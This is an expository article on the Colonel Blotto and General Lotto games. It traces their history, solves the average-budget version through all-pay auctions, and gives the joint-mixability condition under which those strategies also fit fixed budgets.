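# The Colonel Blotto game: fixed budgets compared with budgets that hold only on average

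## The rules, and two ways to limit spending

The Colonel Blotto game is a two-player model of competition with limited resources. Each player has a budget and secretly splits it among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield takes its whole value, and each player tries to win as much total value as possible. Although the game's terms are military, *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) lists marketing, elections, innovation contests and network security among its applications.

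A player with a predictable plan tends to lose, so good players randomize their allocations. A budget can then limit either every allocation a player might make or only the player's average spending. Game theorists keep the name Colonel Blotto for the game with the first kind of budget and call the game with the second kind General Lotto. The other rules are the same, but General Lotto has a closed-form solution for any budgets and values, as Paarporn and Marden (2026) point out in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Colonel Blotto has one only in special cases.

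### Origins

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in a 1921 note, seven years before John von Neumann published the founding theorem of game theory. The Econometric Society (1953) published a four-page English translation of the note in its journal, *Econometrica*. In a 1938 book by Borel on probability and games of chance, Borel and Jean Ville published a solution for three equally valuable battlefields and equal budgets. The book also has a chapter by Ville on the general theory of games of skill, according to Shafer (2009), *A comprehensive list of the publications of Jean André Ville (1910–1989)*.

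The next advance came from RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, Gross and Wagner (1950) had the colonel and "the enemy" compete for hills of different value. They solved the game for two hills with any budgets, for three hills with equal budgets, and for any larger number of hills when the budgets are equal and the hills have equal value. According to Paarporn and Marden, the two-hill solution remained the state of the art for more than fifty years.

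The colonel's name is older than the 1950 memorandum that Paarporn and Marden credit with introducing it. In *Colonel Richard's Game*, Grometstein and Shoham (1989) traced the name to a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who already wrote as if readers should know the colonel. They traced it from there to a puzzle by Hubert Phillips, who signed himself "Caliban". In the puzzle, Colonel Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, which three enemy units hold in an unknown arrangement. The puzzle book probably dates from 1933, the year given by Grometstein and Shoham and in the reference list of Washburn's *Blotto Politics*, although Washburn's *Blotto Games* (2014) gives 1924.

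### The rules

The stronger player, A, has a budget of 1, which sets the unit for all spending. The weaker player, B, has a budget of $b$, where $0 < b \le 1$, so $b$ is also the ratio of B's budget to A's. There are $n$ battlefields. Battlefield $i$ is worth $v_i > 0$ to both players, and the values sum to 1.

An allocation is a list of non-negative amounts, one for each battlefield. A chooses $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and B chooses $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, simultaneously. The higher amount on a battlefield wins its whole value, however narrow the margin, and a tie splits the value equally. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, write $h(s,t)$ for the share that goes to a player who sends $s$ against $t$: it is 1 if $s > t$, one half if $s = t$, and 0 if $s < t$. A's payoff adds up A's shares, each multiplied by the value of its battlefield:

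$$u_A(x,y) = v_1 h(x_1, y_1) + v_2 h(x_2, y_2) + \dots + v_n h(x_n, y_n).$$

For B's payoff, $u_B(x,y)$, swap $x_i$ and $y_i$ in every term.

Because the two shares on each battlefield add to 1, the two payoffs also add to 1. The game is therefore constant-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Resources left over at the end are worth nothing, and adding them to any battlefield can only help or make no difference, so a player never gains by holding some back. Gross and Wagner required both sides to spend everything. They also scored the game differently. The colonel gained a battlefield's value if he won it, lost that value if the enemy won it, and got zero for a tie. When the values sum to 1, this score equals $2u_A - 1$, so the game is the same on another scale.

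Here is one round with three battlefields worth 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and with $b = 0.9$.

| Battlefield | Value | A sends | B sends | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

### Why predictable players lose

If B had known A's allocation in advance, B could have sent 0.51 to battlefield 1 and 0.31 to battlefield 2, narrowly winning both and collecting 0.75 instead of 0.475. But if A had anticipated that reply, with B's remaining 0.08 on battlefield 3, A could have sent 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 to the three battlefields and won all three.

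B can win two of the three battlefields against any fixed allocation that it can predict. The two battlefields where A sends least receive at most two thirds of A's budget in total, so B's 0.9 is enough to top both amounts. B gives up only the third battlefield, which is worth at most 0.40, so a predictable A never gets more than 0.40. A can secure that much by sending everything to battlefield 1. A predictable B does even worse, because A has 0.1 more and can outbid B on every battlefield.

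This argument holds only if the budgets are fairly close. If B had less than a third of A's budget, A could announce that it would put a third of its budget on each battlefield and still win all of them.

In the example, A gets 0.40 if A has to show the plan first and the full 1 if B does. Ville (2009), in *Game theory, duality, economic growth*, a translation of a 1983 essay, recalled how Borel's lectures dealt with this kind of problem. Borel imagined that each player has a library of instruction manuals, each of which says what to do in every situation. Any manual can lose to another, so the player draws one at random, and Ville wrote that "skill is a matter of choosing the probabilities well."

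A mixed strategy is such a draw, described by a probability distribution over allocations. Suppose A picks two of the three battlefields at random and sends one half to each. This is a poor strategy because B can send 0.51 to battlefield 1, winning it for certain, and split the remaining 0.39 between the other two. B wins each of those when A has sent nothing there, which happens one time in three. B therefore expects $0.40 + \tfrac13(0.35 + 0.25) = 0.60$, and A expects 0.40 again. The strategy is weak because it has atoms, meaning amounts that A plays with positive probability (here 0 and one half), and B can send slightly more than those amounts.

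A pair of mixed strategies $(\mu_A^*, \mu_B^*)$ is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing alone. In a constant-sum game a single chain of inequalities expresses this. For all strategies $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ that the players' budgets allow,

$$u_A(\mu_A, \mu_B^*) \;\le\; u_A(\mu_A^*, \mu_B^*) \;\le\; u_A(\mu_A^*, \mu_B),$$

where $u_A$ now stands for A's expected payoff. The right-hand inequality means that $\mu_A^*$ guarantees A the middle amount against anything B does, even if B knows the probabilities and lacks only the outcome of the draw. By the left-hand one, $\mu_B^*$ keeps A from getting more. The middle amount is therefore the same in every equilibrium, and game theorists call it the value of the game. In the example it is 0.55 for A, by a formula derived in the next section. An ε-equilibrium is a looser version, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing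 alone.

A game has a value if the most A can guarantee equals the least to which B can hold A. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value when each player has finitely many options. Here the options form a continuum and the payoff jumps at ties, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. In *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022) use a later, more general existence theorem. Bichler and Ghosh object that its conditions can fail in this game, and instead prove directly that the value exists.

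### Payoffs depend only on the marginals

A draws an allocation $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$, and B draws an allocation $Y$. The joint distribution of $X$ gives the probabilities of whole lists of amounts. The marginal distribution of $X_i$ describes the amount on battlefield $i$ alone. Many joint distributions can share the same marginals, and each is called a coupling of those marginals.

For example, when A picks two battlefields, each battlefield receives one half with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3. If A instead makes an independent draw for each of the three battlefields at the same odds, the marginals stay the same but the joint distribution changes. A now sometimes sends one half to all three battlefields, and sometimes sends nothing to any of them.

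A's expected payoff is the same in both cases. Because the payoff is a sum over battlefields, its expectation is the sum of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_A(X,Y)] = \sum_{i=1}^n v_i \left( P(X_i > Y_i) + \tfrac12 P(X_i = Y_i) \right).$$

This holds no matter how $X_1, \dots, X_n$ depend on one another. The players draw independently, so each term involves only A's and B's marginals on that battlefield.

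B's allocation in the table, (0.30, 0.40, 0.20), illustrates this. If A picks two battlefields, the three equally likely payoffs are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60, which average 2/3. If A draws independently for each battlefield, A wins each with probability 2/3, so the expected payoff is again 2/3. Only the average matters, even though payoffs in single rounds vary more in the second case, from 0 to 1.

The result depends on the payoff being a sum. If A only wanted to win a majority of the battlefields, picking two battlefields would succeed every time against the same allocation, while independent draws would succeed in only 20 cases out of 27. This difference does not arise in Borel's three-battlefield game. Sobolev's *On a game of Borel* (1970) states that game with equal budgets and a payoff that depends only on the sign of the product of the three differences. With equal budgets nobody can win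 all three battlefields, so, ties aside, one player always wins two and the other wins one. Maximizing the chance of winning a majority is then the same as maximizing the average number of battlefields won.

Gross and Wagner used the marginals as a shortcut in 1950. For three equal hills and equal budgets, they gave several quite different ways to draw an allocation. They could verify each one just by checking that the amount on each hill, taken alone, was uniformly distributed between 0 and two thirds of the budget. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson later turned the shortcut into a general method of working out the marginals first and then looking for a joint distribution that has them.

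### The two budget constraints

The almost-sure budget constraint requires every allocation a player might draw to fit the budget, with probability one:

$$P\left(\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \le 1\right) = 1, \qquad P\left(\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \le b\right) = 1.$$

This is the fixed or hard budget of the Colonel Blotto game. The General Lotto game replaces it, for both players, with the expected budget constraint:

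$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[X_i] \le 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[Y_i] \le b.$$

Any strategy that satisfies the first satisfies the second, since a total that never exceeds the budget can't exceed it on average. The converse fails, and A's three independent draws show how. A sends an average of one third to each battlefield, so the average total is exactly 1 and the strategy is legal in General Lotto. Single totals are another matter:

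| Total spending | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 |
| 1/2 | 6/27 |
| 1 | 12/27 |
| 3/2 | 8/27 |

A spends 1.5 times the budget in 8 cases out of 27, which is not allowed in Colonel Blotto. Picking two battlefields at random is allowed in both games, because A then always spends exactly the budget of 1.

Requiring the budget to hold only on average gives both players more strategies, so it isn't obvious in advance which of them gains. The problem gets easier because the expected constraint is a sum of averages, one for each battlefield. Like the payoff, it therefore depends only on the marginal distribution for each battlefield. A General Lotto player can choose these distributions and ignore how the amounts vary together.

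A Colonel Blotto player's second task, which Perchet and colleagues separate from the first, is to couple the marginals so that the total never exceeds the budget. For the marginals in the example, picking two battlefields out of three achieves this. Some other marginals have no such coupling. For example, A might have a budget of 1 but send 2 to battlefield 1 half of the time and otherwise spend nothing. The average is 1, so the expected constraint holds, but A exceeds the budget whenever it sends 2, however the marginals are coupled.

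## Why the game has a closed-form solution when the budget binds only on average

A budget links the battlefields, because a unit sent to one is no longer available for the others. When the budget binds only on average, a penalty per unit can replace it. The game then splits into separate contests, one for each battlefield, which economists already knew how to solve.

### A price in place of the budget

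Hold B's strategy fixed, and let $F_{B,i}(x)$ be the probability that B sends at most $x$ to battlefield $i$. Leaving ties aside, this is also the probability that A wins the battlefield by sending $x$. A's problem is to choose random amounts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[v_i F_{B,i}(X_i)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[X_i] \le 1.$$

Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on the limited resource. Instead of facing a budget, A pays $\lambda_A$ for every unit it sends, and maximizes

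$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[v_i F_{B,i}(X_i) - \lambda_A X_i\big].$$

A wants to spend more than 1 on average if the price is too low and less than 1 if it is too high. At the right price, one of A's best strategies spends exactly 1 on average, and that strategy also solves the original problem. B's problem has the same form, with its own price $\lambda_B$.

Each term of the new sum involves a single battlefield, so A can maximize the terms one by one. A fixed budget doesn't allow this, because if A sends 0.6 to one battlefield in a particular draw, it has at most 0.4 left for the others, whatever the penalty per unit.

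Dividing a term by $\lambda_A$ doesn't change which amounts are best, and it puts the problem in a familiar form:

$$\frac{v_i}{\lambda_A} F_{B,i}(x) - x.$$

This is the expected profit of someone who bids $x$ for a prize worth $v_i/\lambda_A$ and pays the bid whether or not it wins.

### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder gets the prize, but every bidder pays their bid. Economists use it to model lobbying and research races, where the losers don't get their money back either.

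Suppose a prize is worth \$10 to one bidder and \$8 to the other, and both know this. Both have to be unpredictable, so they randomize their bids. If the \$10 bidder always bid the same amount below \$8, the \$8 bidder would top it. If the \$10 bidder always bid \$8, the \$8 bidder would stay out, and a bid of one cent would have been enough to win. A bidder who randomizes must expect the same profit from every bid it uses, since otherwise it would drop the less profitable ones.

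The \$8 bidder never bids more than \$8, so the \$10 bidder can make almost \$2 for certain by bidding slightly more than \$8. The \$8 bidder only breaks even, because of what happens at the lowest bids, which are close to zero. The bidders can't both bid exactly zero with positive probability, because either of them would gain by adding a cent. One of them therefore almost never wins with its lowest bids and makes no profit from them, so it makes no profit from its other bids either. This must be the \$8 bidder, since the \$10 bidder is sure of almost \$2.

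These profits determine the bids. For the \$8 bidder to break even at every bid $x$ up to \$8, its chance of winning must be $x/8$, so the \$10 bidder must bid uniformly between \$0 and \$8. For the \$10 bidder to make \$2 at every bid $x$, its chance of winning must be $(2+x)/10$. This chance is 0.2 for bids barely above zero, so the \$8 bidder must bid nothing one time in five. The rest of the time, it bids uniformly between \$0 and \$8.

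The same reasoning works for any two valuations $H \ge L > 0$:

| Bidder | Bids zero with probability | Otherwise bids | Average bid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher valuation, $H$ | 0 | uniformly on $[0, L]$ | $L/2$ | $H - L$ |
| Lower valuation, $L$ | $1 - L/H$ | uniformly on $[0, L]$ | $L^2/(2H)$ | 0 |

Kovenock and Roberson rely on Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, for the result that the equilibrium with two bidders is unique. That paper also covers auctions with more bidders and lists many other games with sudden jumps in payoff that have the same structure.

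### Finding the two prices

On battlefield $i$, A is a bidder with valuation $v_i/\lambda_A$ and B a bidder with valuation $v_i/\lambda_B$. Suppose that A's price is no higher than B's, so that A has the higher valuation. According to the table, A's average bid is then $v_i/(2\lambda_B)$ and B's is $v_i\lambda_A/(2\lambda_B^2)$. Adding these up over all battlefields, whose values sum to 1, and setting the totals equal to the budgets gives

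$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_B} = 1, \qquad \frac{\lambda_A}{2\lambda_B^2} = b.$$

The solution is $\lambda_B = \tfrac12$ and $\lambda_A = \tfrac{b}{2}$. Since $b \le 1$, $\lambda_A$ is no higher than $\lambda_B$. If it were higher, B would outspend A on every battlefield, which would exceed B's budget.

The Lagrange multiplier on each player's budget measures how much a small increase in that budget raises the player's payoff. When $b = 0.8$, another 0.01 of budget adds 0.005 to B's payoff and about 0.004 to A's.

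With these prices, A's valuation of battlefield $i$ is $2v_i/b$ and B's is $2v_i$. The auction's solution becomes the General Lotto equilibrium:

- A's amount on battlefield $i$ is uniform on $[0, 2v_i]$.
- B's amount is zero with probability $1-b$, and otherwise uniform on $[0, 2v_i]$.

A spends $v_i$ on battlefield $i$ on average, and B spends $b v_i$. B contests each battlefield with probability $b$. When it does, both players draw their spending from the same distribution, so each wins half the time. B therefore wins each battlefield with probability $b/2$. Since the values sum to 1, B's expected payoff is $b/2$ and A's is $1 - b/2$. In the earlier example with three battlefields and $b = 0.9$, A's expected payoff is 0.55.

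### A direct proof

The auction explains where the strategies come from, but Bichler and Ghosh check them without it in a proof of only a few lines.

Suppose A plays its equilibrium strategy and B sends $y_i$ to battlefield $i$. B wins with probability $y_i/(2v_i)$, or with certainty if $y_i$ is above $2v_i$. In either case the expected value that B wins there is at most

$$v_i \cdot \frac{y_i}{2v_i} = \frac{y_i}{2}.$$

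Each unit therefore wins B at most half a unit of value, wherever B sends it. B has $b$ units on average, so no strategy gives B more than $b/2$.

Now suppose B plays its equilibrium strategy and A sends $x_i$. A beats B's zero bids, which have probability $1-b$, and beats B's other bids with probability at most $x_i/(2v_i)$. The expected value that A wins is at most

$$v_i\left((1-b) + b\,\frac{x_i}{2v_i}\right) = (1-b)v_i + \frac{b\,x_i}{2}.$$

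If $x_i = 0$, A only ties with B's zero bids and gets less than this. A spends at most 1 on average, so summing over the battlefields shows that A gets at most $(1-b) + b/2 = 1 - b/2$.

The two limits add up to 1, and each player reaches its limit when both use the equilibrium strategies. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

B can also secure $b/2$ against any strategy it knows A will use, without working out any distributions. B copies A's strategy with probability $b$ and sends nothing the rest of the time. A's strategy uses at most 1 on average, so B uses at most $b$ on average. When B copies, the game is symmetric and B expects half of the total value, so it expects $b/2$ overall. Kovenock and Roberson use this method in one of their proofs. It works only when the budget binds on average, because with a fixed budget smaller than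 A's, B could not copy an allocation on which A spends everything.

### An example with four battlefields

Let the battlefields be worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and let $b = 0.8$. On each battlefield, A draws its allocation uniformly from the range in the table. B sends nothing with probability 0.2 and otherwise draws uniformly from the same range.

| Battlefield | Value | Range | A's average spending | B's average spending | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
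|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both budgets balance on average, and the payoffs are 0.6 and 0.4, as the formulas require.

Many of B's replies to A's strategy do equally well. B could send 0.8 to battlefield 1 every time, which always wins it and earns 0.4. B could also send 0.2 to each battlefield, winning them with probabilities 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. This earns an expected 0.1 on each battlefield and 0.4 in total. A reply does worse only if it wastes resources, for example by sending 0.8 to battlefield 4, which earns only 0.1 and where 0.2 is always enough to win.

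B still has to randomize, because A could exploit any fixed reply that it predicted. Against B's equilibrium strategy, A gets 0.6 by sending exactly 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 every time, the same as it gets by randomizing. If A sends its whole budget to battlefield 1, it gets only 0.46. The last 0.2 is wasted, since B never sends more than 0.8 there, and A sends nothing to the other battlefields, so it can only tie there when B also sends nothing.

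Since only the marginals matter, A could draw its four amounts independently, or draw a single number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 2 and send $0.4U$, $0.3U$, $0.2U$ and $0.1U$. Either way, A's total exceeds the budget of 1 half the time.

### Only the budget ratio matters for payoffs

The payoffs $1 - b/2$ and $b/2$ do not depend on the number of battlefields or their individual values. Paarporn and Marden note the stark contrast with Colonel Blotto, where unequal values make the analysis much harder.

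As the direct proof shows, each unit of resources B sends to any battlefield wins half a unit of value on average against A's strategy, as long as B sends no more than $2v_i$ there. Splitting a battlefield worth 0.4 into two worth 0.2 therefore changes the ranges from which the players draw, but not what a unit of resources can win. The payoffs are the same even with a single battlefield worth 1. In Colonel Blotto the single-battlefield game is trivial, because A sends everything and wins whenever $b < 1$. In General Lotto B still gets $b/2$, by sending nothing with probability $1-b$ and otherwise drawing an amount between 0 and 2.

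For the weaker player, the payoff rises in proportion to its own budget. For the stronger player, more resources bring diminishing returns:

| A's budget as a multiple of B's | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

However large A's advantage is, B keeps something, because B can save its resources for rare, large bids.

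### Uniqueness

Kovenock and Roberson prove that, with common values and positive budgets, every equilibrium of General Lotto has the marginals above. When B's budget is strictly smaller than A's, a short argument shows why A must use its marginals in equilibrium.

In any equilibrium A must hold B to $b/2$. Suppose that A used a strategy against which some amount $t$, sent to battlefield $i$ alone, earned B more than $t/2$. B could start from the copying strategy, which earns half a unit of value for each unit spent. It could then copy slightly less often and use the savings to send $t$ to battlefield $i$ on some of the occasions when it would have stayed out. That would bring B more than $b/2$. So A must make sure that

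$$P(X_i < t) \le \frac{t}{2v_i} \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

The uniform distribution on $[0, 2v_i]$ meets this requirement with no slack at any $t$, and its average is $v_i$. Any other distribution that meets the requirement puts more weight on large amounts, so its average is higher. The averages $v_i$ use up A's whole budget, so A must use the uniform distribution on every battlefield.

The proof by Kovenock and Roberson also covers both players and equal budgets. It first fixes the average amount each player sends to each battlefield. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its distribution on one battlefield while keeping the average there the same. Each battlefield is therefore a separate General Lotto game with the two averages as budgets, and such a game has only one equilibrium when both averages are positive.

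Both players' average allocations must be positive on every battlefield. If both players left a battlefield empty, they would split its value, and either could win all of it by moving a tiny amount there while giving up almost nothing elsewhere. If only one player left it empty, the other could still win it with a much smaller allocation and move the rest to a contested battlefield. Each player then only has to choose its averages. Each player's payoff is a concave function of its own averages, so the conditions for a maximum again involve the two prices, and when the values are common to both players, only one pair of prices balances both budgets.

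This last part of the proof builds on work by the game theorist Sergiu Hart, who used the connection with auctions in the opposite direction. In *Allocation Games with Caps*, he uses the solution of the Lotto game to reduce all-pay auctions to simpler games about expenditure.

Only the marginals are unique, not the joint distribution, as the two ways of drawing A's amounts in the example show. Perchet and colleagues therefore count all General Lotto strategies with the same marginals as one strategy. The result also requires B to have some resources, because otherwise A could win everything with any distribution that fits the budget and always sends a positive amount to each battlefield.

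### How the solution developed

The solution emerged in stages, in papers on different subjects. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 2011, first published in 1980) contains the solution for equal budgets. Two investors each have one unit of capital, and each wants only to end up with more money than the other. They may invest random amounts, as long as the average is 1. The best policy is to draw an amount uniformly between 0 and 2 and invest it in the portfolio that maximizes the expected logarithm of the return. Maximizing this quantity also makes the portfolio grow fastest over many repeated investments.

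If cash is the only asset, the investors are playing General Lotto on one battlefield with equal budgets. The general case uses the same reasoning as the direct proof. An opponent who ends up with $w$ times what the portfolio returns beats the random multiple with probability at most $w/2$. The average of $w$ is at most 1 under any policy, so the opponent wins with probability at most $1/2$.

In Myerson (1993), *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, the battlefields are voters. Each candidate draws a separate offer for every voter from a distribution of non-negative amounts with mean 1. With two candidates, this is again the game with equal budgets, in which offers are uniform between 0 and 2, so candidates treat identical voters very unequally. Myerson compared electoral systems and found that promises were most unequal under rules that guarantee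 minorities representation in multi-seat elections. Myerson chose the average budget as a simplification and, in a passage that Paarporn and Marden quote, expected it to help researchers "get results about more complicated situations".

Kovenock and Roberson credit the payoffs for unequal budgets to Sahuguet and Persico (2006), *Campaign spending regulation in a model of redistributive politics*. In that paper's model, one party is at a disadvantage because voters think less of it. The disadvantage gives that party more reason to court a favored minority and take everything from another group of voters, much as B abandons a share $1-b$ of the battlefields. Campaign-finance rules that bring the parties closer together can reduce this favoritism, just as B abandons fewer battlefields when $b$ is closer to 1.

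Elections also led researchers to study battlefields of unequal value. Washburn's *Blotto Politics* (2013) models the US Electoral College, where states have different numbers of electoral votes, with a known budget for each party. Kovenock and Roberson cite it and their own 2008 paper on electoral poaching as earlier work on General Lotto games in which battlefields differ in value but both players value each one the same.

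Their generalization, published in *Economic Theory* in 2021 after circulating as a working paper, lets each player assign its own values to the battlefields. The common-value solution follows as a corollary. With player-specific values the prices still exist, but more than one pair can balance the budgets, so the game can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

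## When average-budget strategies can be made to respect a fixed budget

With three battlefields worth a third each and a budget of 1 for both players, each player's amount on each battlefield is uniform on $[0, \tfrac23]$ in the General Lotto equilibrium. If a player draws the three amounts independently, the total averages 1 but can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By symmetry it exceeds the budget half the time, and about 7% of the time it exceeds 1.5. General Lotto allows this because the budget only has to hold on average, but Colonel Blotto requires every draw to stay within it.

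To stay within a fixed budget, the player has to keep the same marginals and correlate the amounts, so that a large amount on one battlefield comes with small amounts on the others. If both players can do this, the General Lotto solution also solves Colonel Blotto.

### Why the total has to be constant

The fixed budget only requires A's total $S$ to be at most 1, but Bichler and Ghosh point out that a coupling that respects the budget must spend exactly 1 on every draw. The marginals fix the average of $S$ at 1 under any coupling. If $S$ never exceeds 1, the unspent amount $1 - S$ is never negative and averages zero, so it must be zero with probability one. If A sometimes spent 0.9, it would have to spend more than 1 at other times to keep the same average. Likewise, B's total must always be $b$.

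A constant total has zero variance, so with three equal battlefields the correlation between two amounts must average $-\tfrac12$ over the three pairs. General Lotto also allows a player to draw a single number $U$ and send an amount proportional to $U$ to every battlefield, which gives each pair a correlation of 1. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) contrasts amounts that all rise and fall together, which give the sum its largest possible variance, with amounts that have a constant sum, which give it the smallest.

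Random amounts $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are jointly mixable if they have a coupling for which

$$Z_1 + \dots + Z_n = \mathbb{E}[Z_1] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[Z_n] \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

Wang and Wang (2015) developed the theory in *Joint Mixability* with risk management in mind. A bank may know how large each of its losses is likely to be but not how the losses depend on one another, and it wants to know how much the total could vary.

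Some amounts are not jointly mixable. Perchet and colleagues give the example of three fair coins, each counting as 0 or 1. Their sum averages 1.5 but is always a whole number, so it can't be constant however the coins depend on one another. If each coin instead shows 1 with probability 2/3, their sum averages 2, and it can be held constant by choosing two of the three coins at random to show 1. This is the earlier strategy of sending half the budget to each of two randomly chosen battlefields, on a different scale. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) contains the general rule that variables equal to 0 or 1 are jointly mixable if and only if their probabilities of being 1 add up to a whole number.

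Nobody has found a comparable test for arbitrary distributions. According to *Joint Exclusivity* (2026), explicit criteria exist only for special families of distributions. The General Lotto marginals belong to one of these families.

### The criterion

In the General Lotto equilibrium, every amount is either zero or uniform on an interval that starts at zero. Suppose that $Z_i$ is zero with probability $1 - p_i$ and otherwise uniform on $[0, \ell_i]$, so that its average is $p_i \ell_i / 2$. Perchet and colleagues prove that such amounts are jointly mixable if and only if

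$$\max_i \ell_i \;\le\; \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^n p_i \ell_i.$$

The right-hand side is the average total, and if a suitable coupling exists, the total always equals this average. The condition therefore means that no single amount can be larger than the total.

For A, $p_i = 1$ and $\ell_i = 2v_i$. The total is 1, so the condition is $2v_i \le 1$ for every battlefield. For B, $p_i = b$ and $\ell_i = 2v_i$. The total is $b$, so the condition is $2v_i \le b$. Since $b \le 1$, B's condition is at least as strict as A's, and both players can fit their General Lotto marginals to fixed budgets if and only if

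$$\max_i v_i \le \frac{b}{2}.$$

If the $n$ battlefields are equally valuable, each is worth $1/n$ and the criterion becomes $b \ge 2/n$. B needs at least two thirds of A's budget with three battlefields, a fifth with ten, and a fiftieth with a hundred.

The number 2 arises in this case because B must always contest at least two battlefields. B contests each battlefield with probability $b$, or $nb$ battlefields on average, so if $nb$ were below 2, it would sometimes contest one or none. Contesting none would leave the budget unspent. Contesting only one would mean sending exactly $b$ there. If that happened with positive probability, B's distribution on some battlefield would have an atom at $b$, which the General Lotto marginals don't have. At the limit, $b = 2/n$, B can pick two battlefields at random and split its budget between them uniformly at random. It then contests each battlefield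 with probability $2/n$ and sends an amount uniform on $[0, 2/n]$ to each one it contests, as those marginals require.

If one battlefield is worth more than half of the total, the criterion fails even for equal budgets, however many other battlefields there are. With only two battlefields, it holds only if their values are equal and the budgets are equal. Gross and Wagner's solution for two battlefields and any budgets therefore needs other marginals in almost every case.

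### Why the condition is necessary

Suppose that some battlefield has $2v_i > b$. B sends it a positive amount with probability $b$, and a fraction $(2v_i - b)/(2v_i)$ of those amounts are larger than $b$. Therefore

$$P(Y_i > b) = b\left(1 - \frac{b}{2v_i}\right) > 0.$$

With this probability B spends more than its whole budget on one battlefield. Correlating the amounts can't prevent this, because the amounts on the other battlefields are never negative and so can't reduce the total. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, observed the same thing in a more general game in which the players may value battlefields differently.

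Kovenock and Roberson illustrate the condition with a picture for three battlefields. B's allocation is a point in space, with one axis for each battlefield. The ranges of B's three amounts form a box with sides $2v_1$, $2v_2$ and $2v_3$, and the allocations that spend exactly $b$ form a triangle whose corners lie at distance $b$ along the axes. If $b$ is at least as long as every side of the box, each amount in B's ranges appears in some allocation on the triangle inside the box. If $2v_1$ is longer than $b$, the box extends past a corner of the triangle, and B's marginal on battlefield 1 includes amounts between $b$ and $2v_1$ that appear in no allocation on the triangle.

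### Why the condition is sufficient

Sufficiency is harder to prove than necessity, because several amounts together might exceed the budget even if none does alone. Vu and colleagues still described it as unknown whether a coupling always exists when each amount fits the budget.

Kovenock and Roberson gave a partial answer by sorting the battlefields into groups of equal value, giving each group a fixed share of the budget, and using Roberson's solution for equal battlefields within each group. With common values, this works if every group contains at least $2/b$ battlefields. Four battlefields with four different values never meet that condition, even when $b = 1$. Other constructions could already handle unequal values when the budgets were equal, but for unequal budgets there was still a gap between the known necessary and sufficient conditions.

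Perchet and colleagues closed the gap with a theorem by Wang and Wang. It concerns random amounts on intervals $[0, \ell_i]$ whose densities never increase, so that larger amounts are never more likely than smaller ones. These amounts are jointly mixable if and only if

$$\max_i \ell_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[Z_i] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i - \max_i \ell_i.$$

The left-hand inequality is the familiar requirement that the largest possible single amount fit within the total. The right-hand inequality requires that the other amounts be able to reach the total when the amount with the longest range is close to zero. For General Lotto marginals, the second inequality follows from the first. An amount that is zero or uniform averages at most half its range, so if the average total is $T$, the ranges add up to at least $2T$. The longest range is at most $T$ by the first inequality, so the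 other ranges add up to at least $T$.

The proof for uniform amounts starts with three amounts, where one range is as long as the other two combined. For example, if the battlefields are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A can draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and send them $1-U$, $0.6U$ and $0.4U$. These amounts always add up to 1, and each is uniform over the range required in General Lotto.

If the longest of three ranges is shorter than the other two combined, Wang and Wang write the three uniform distributions as a mixture of six simpler cases. In each case, the amounts are uniform on parts of the original ranges, and the longest part is again as long as the other two combined. The player picks a case at random, with probabilities that make each amount uniform over its whole range.

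When there are more than three amounts, the proof merges the two with the shortest ranges into a single uniform amount with their combined range. Dividing this amount in proportion to the two ranges recovers the originals. Such a merge never violates the condition, so the proof can repeat this step until three amounts are left.

Decreasing densities are much harder, and the result for them was a conjecture for about four years. Wang and Wang first consider densities shaped like a descending staircase. They split off simpler pieces whose sums are nearly constant, and show that what remains has shorter ranges and can be split the same way again. An approximation argument then extends the result from staircases to all decreasing densities.

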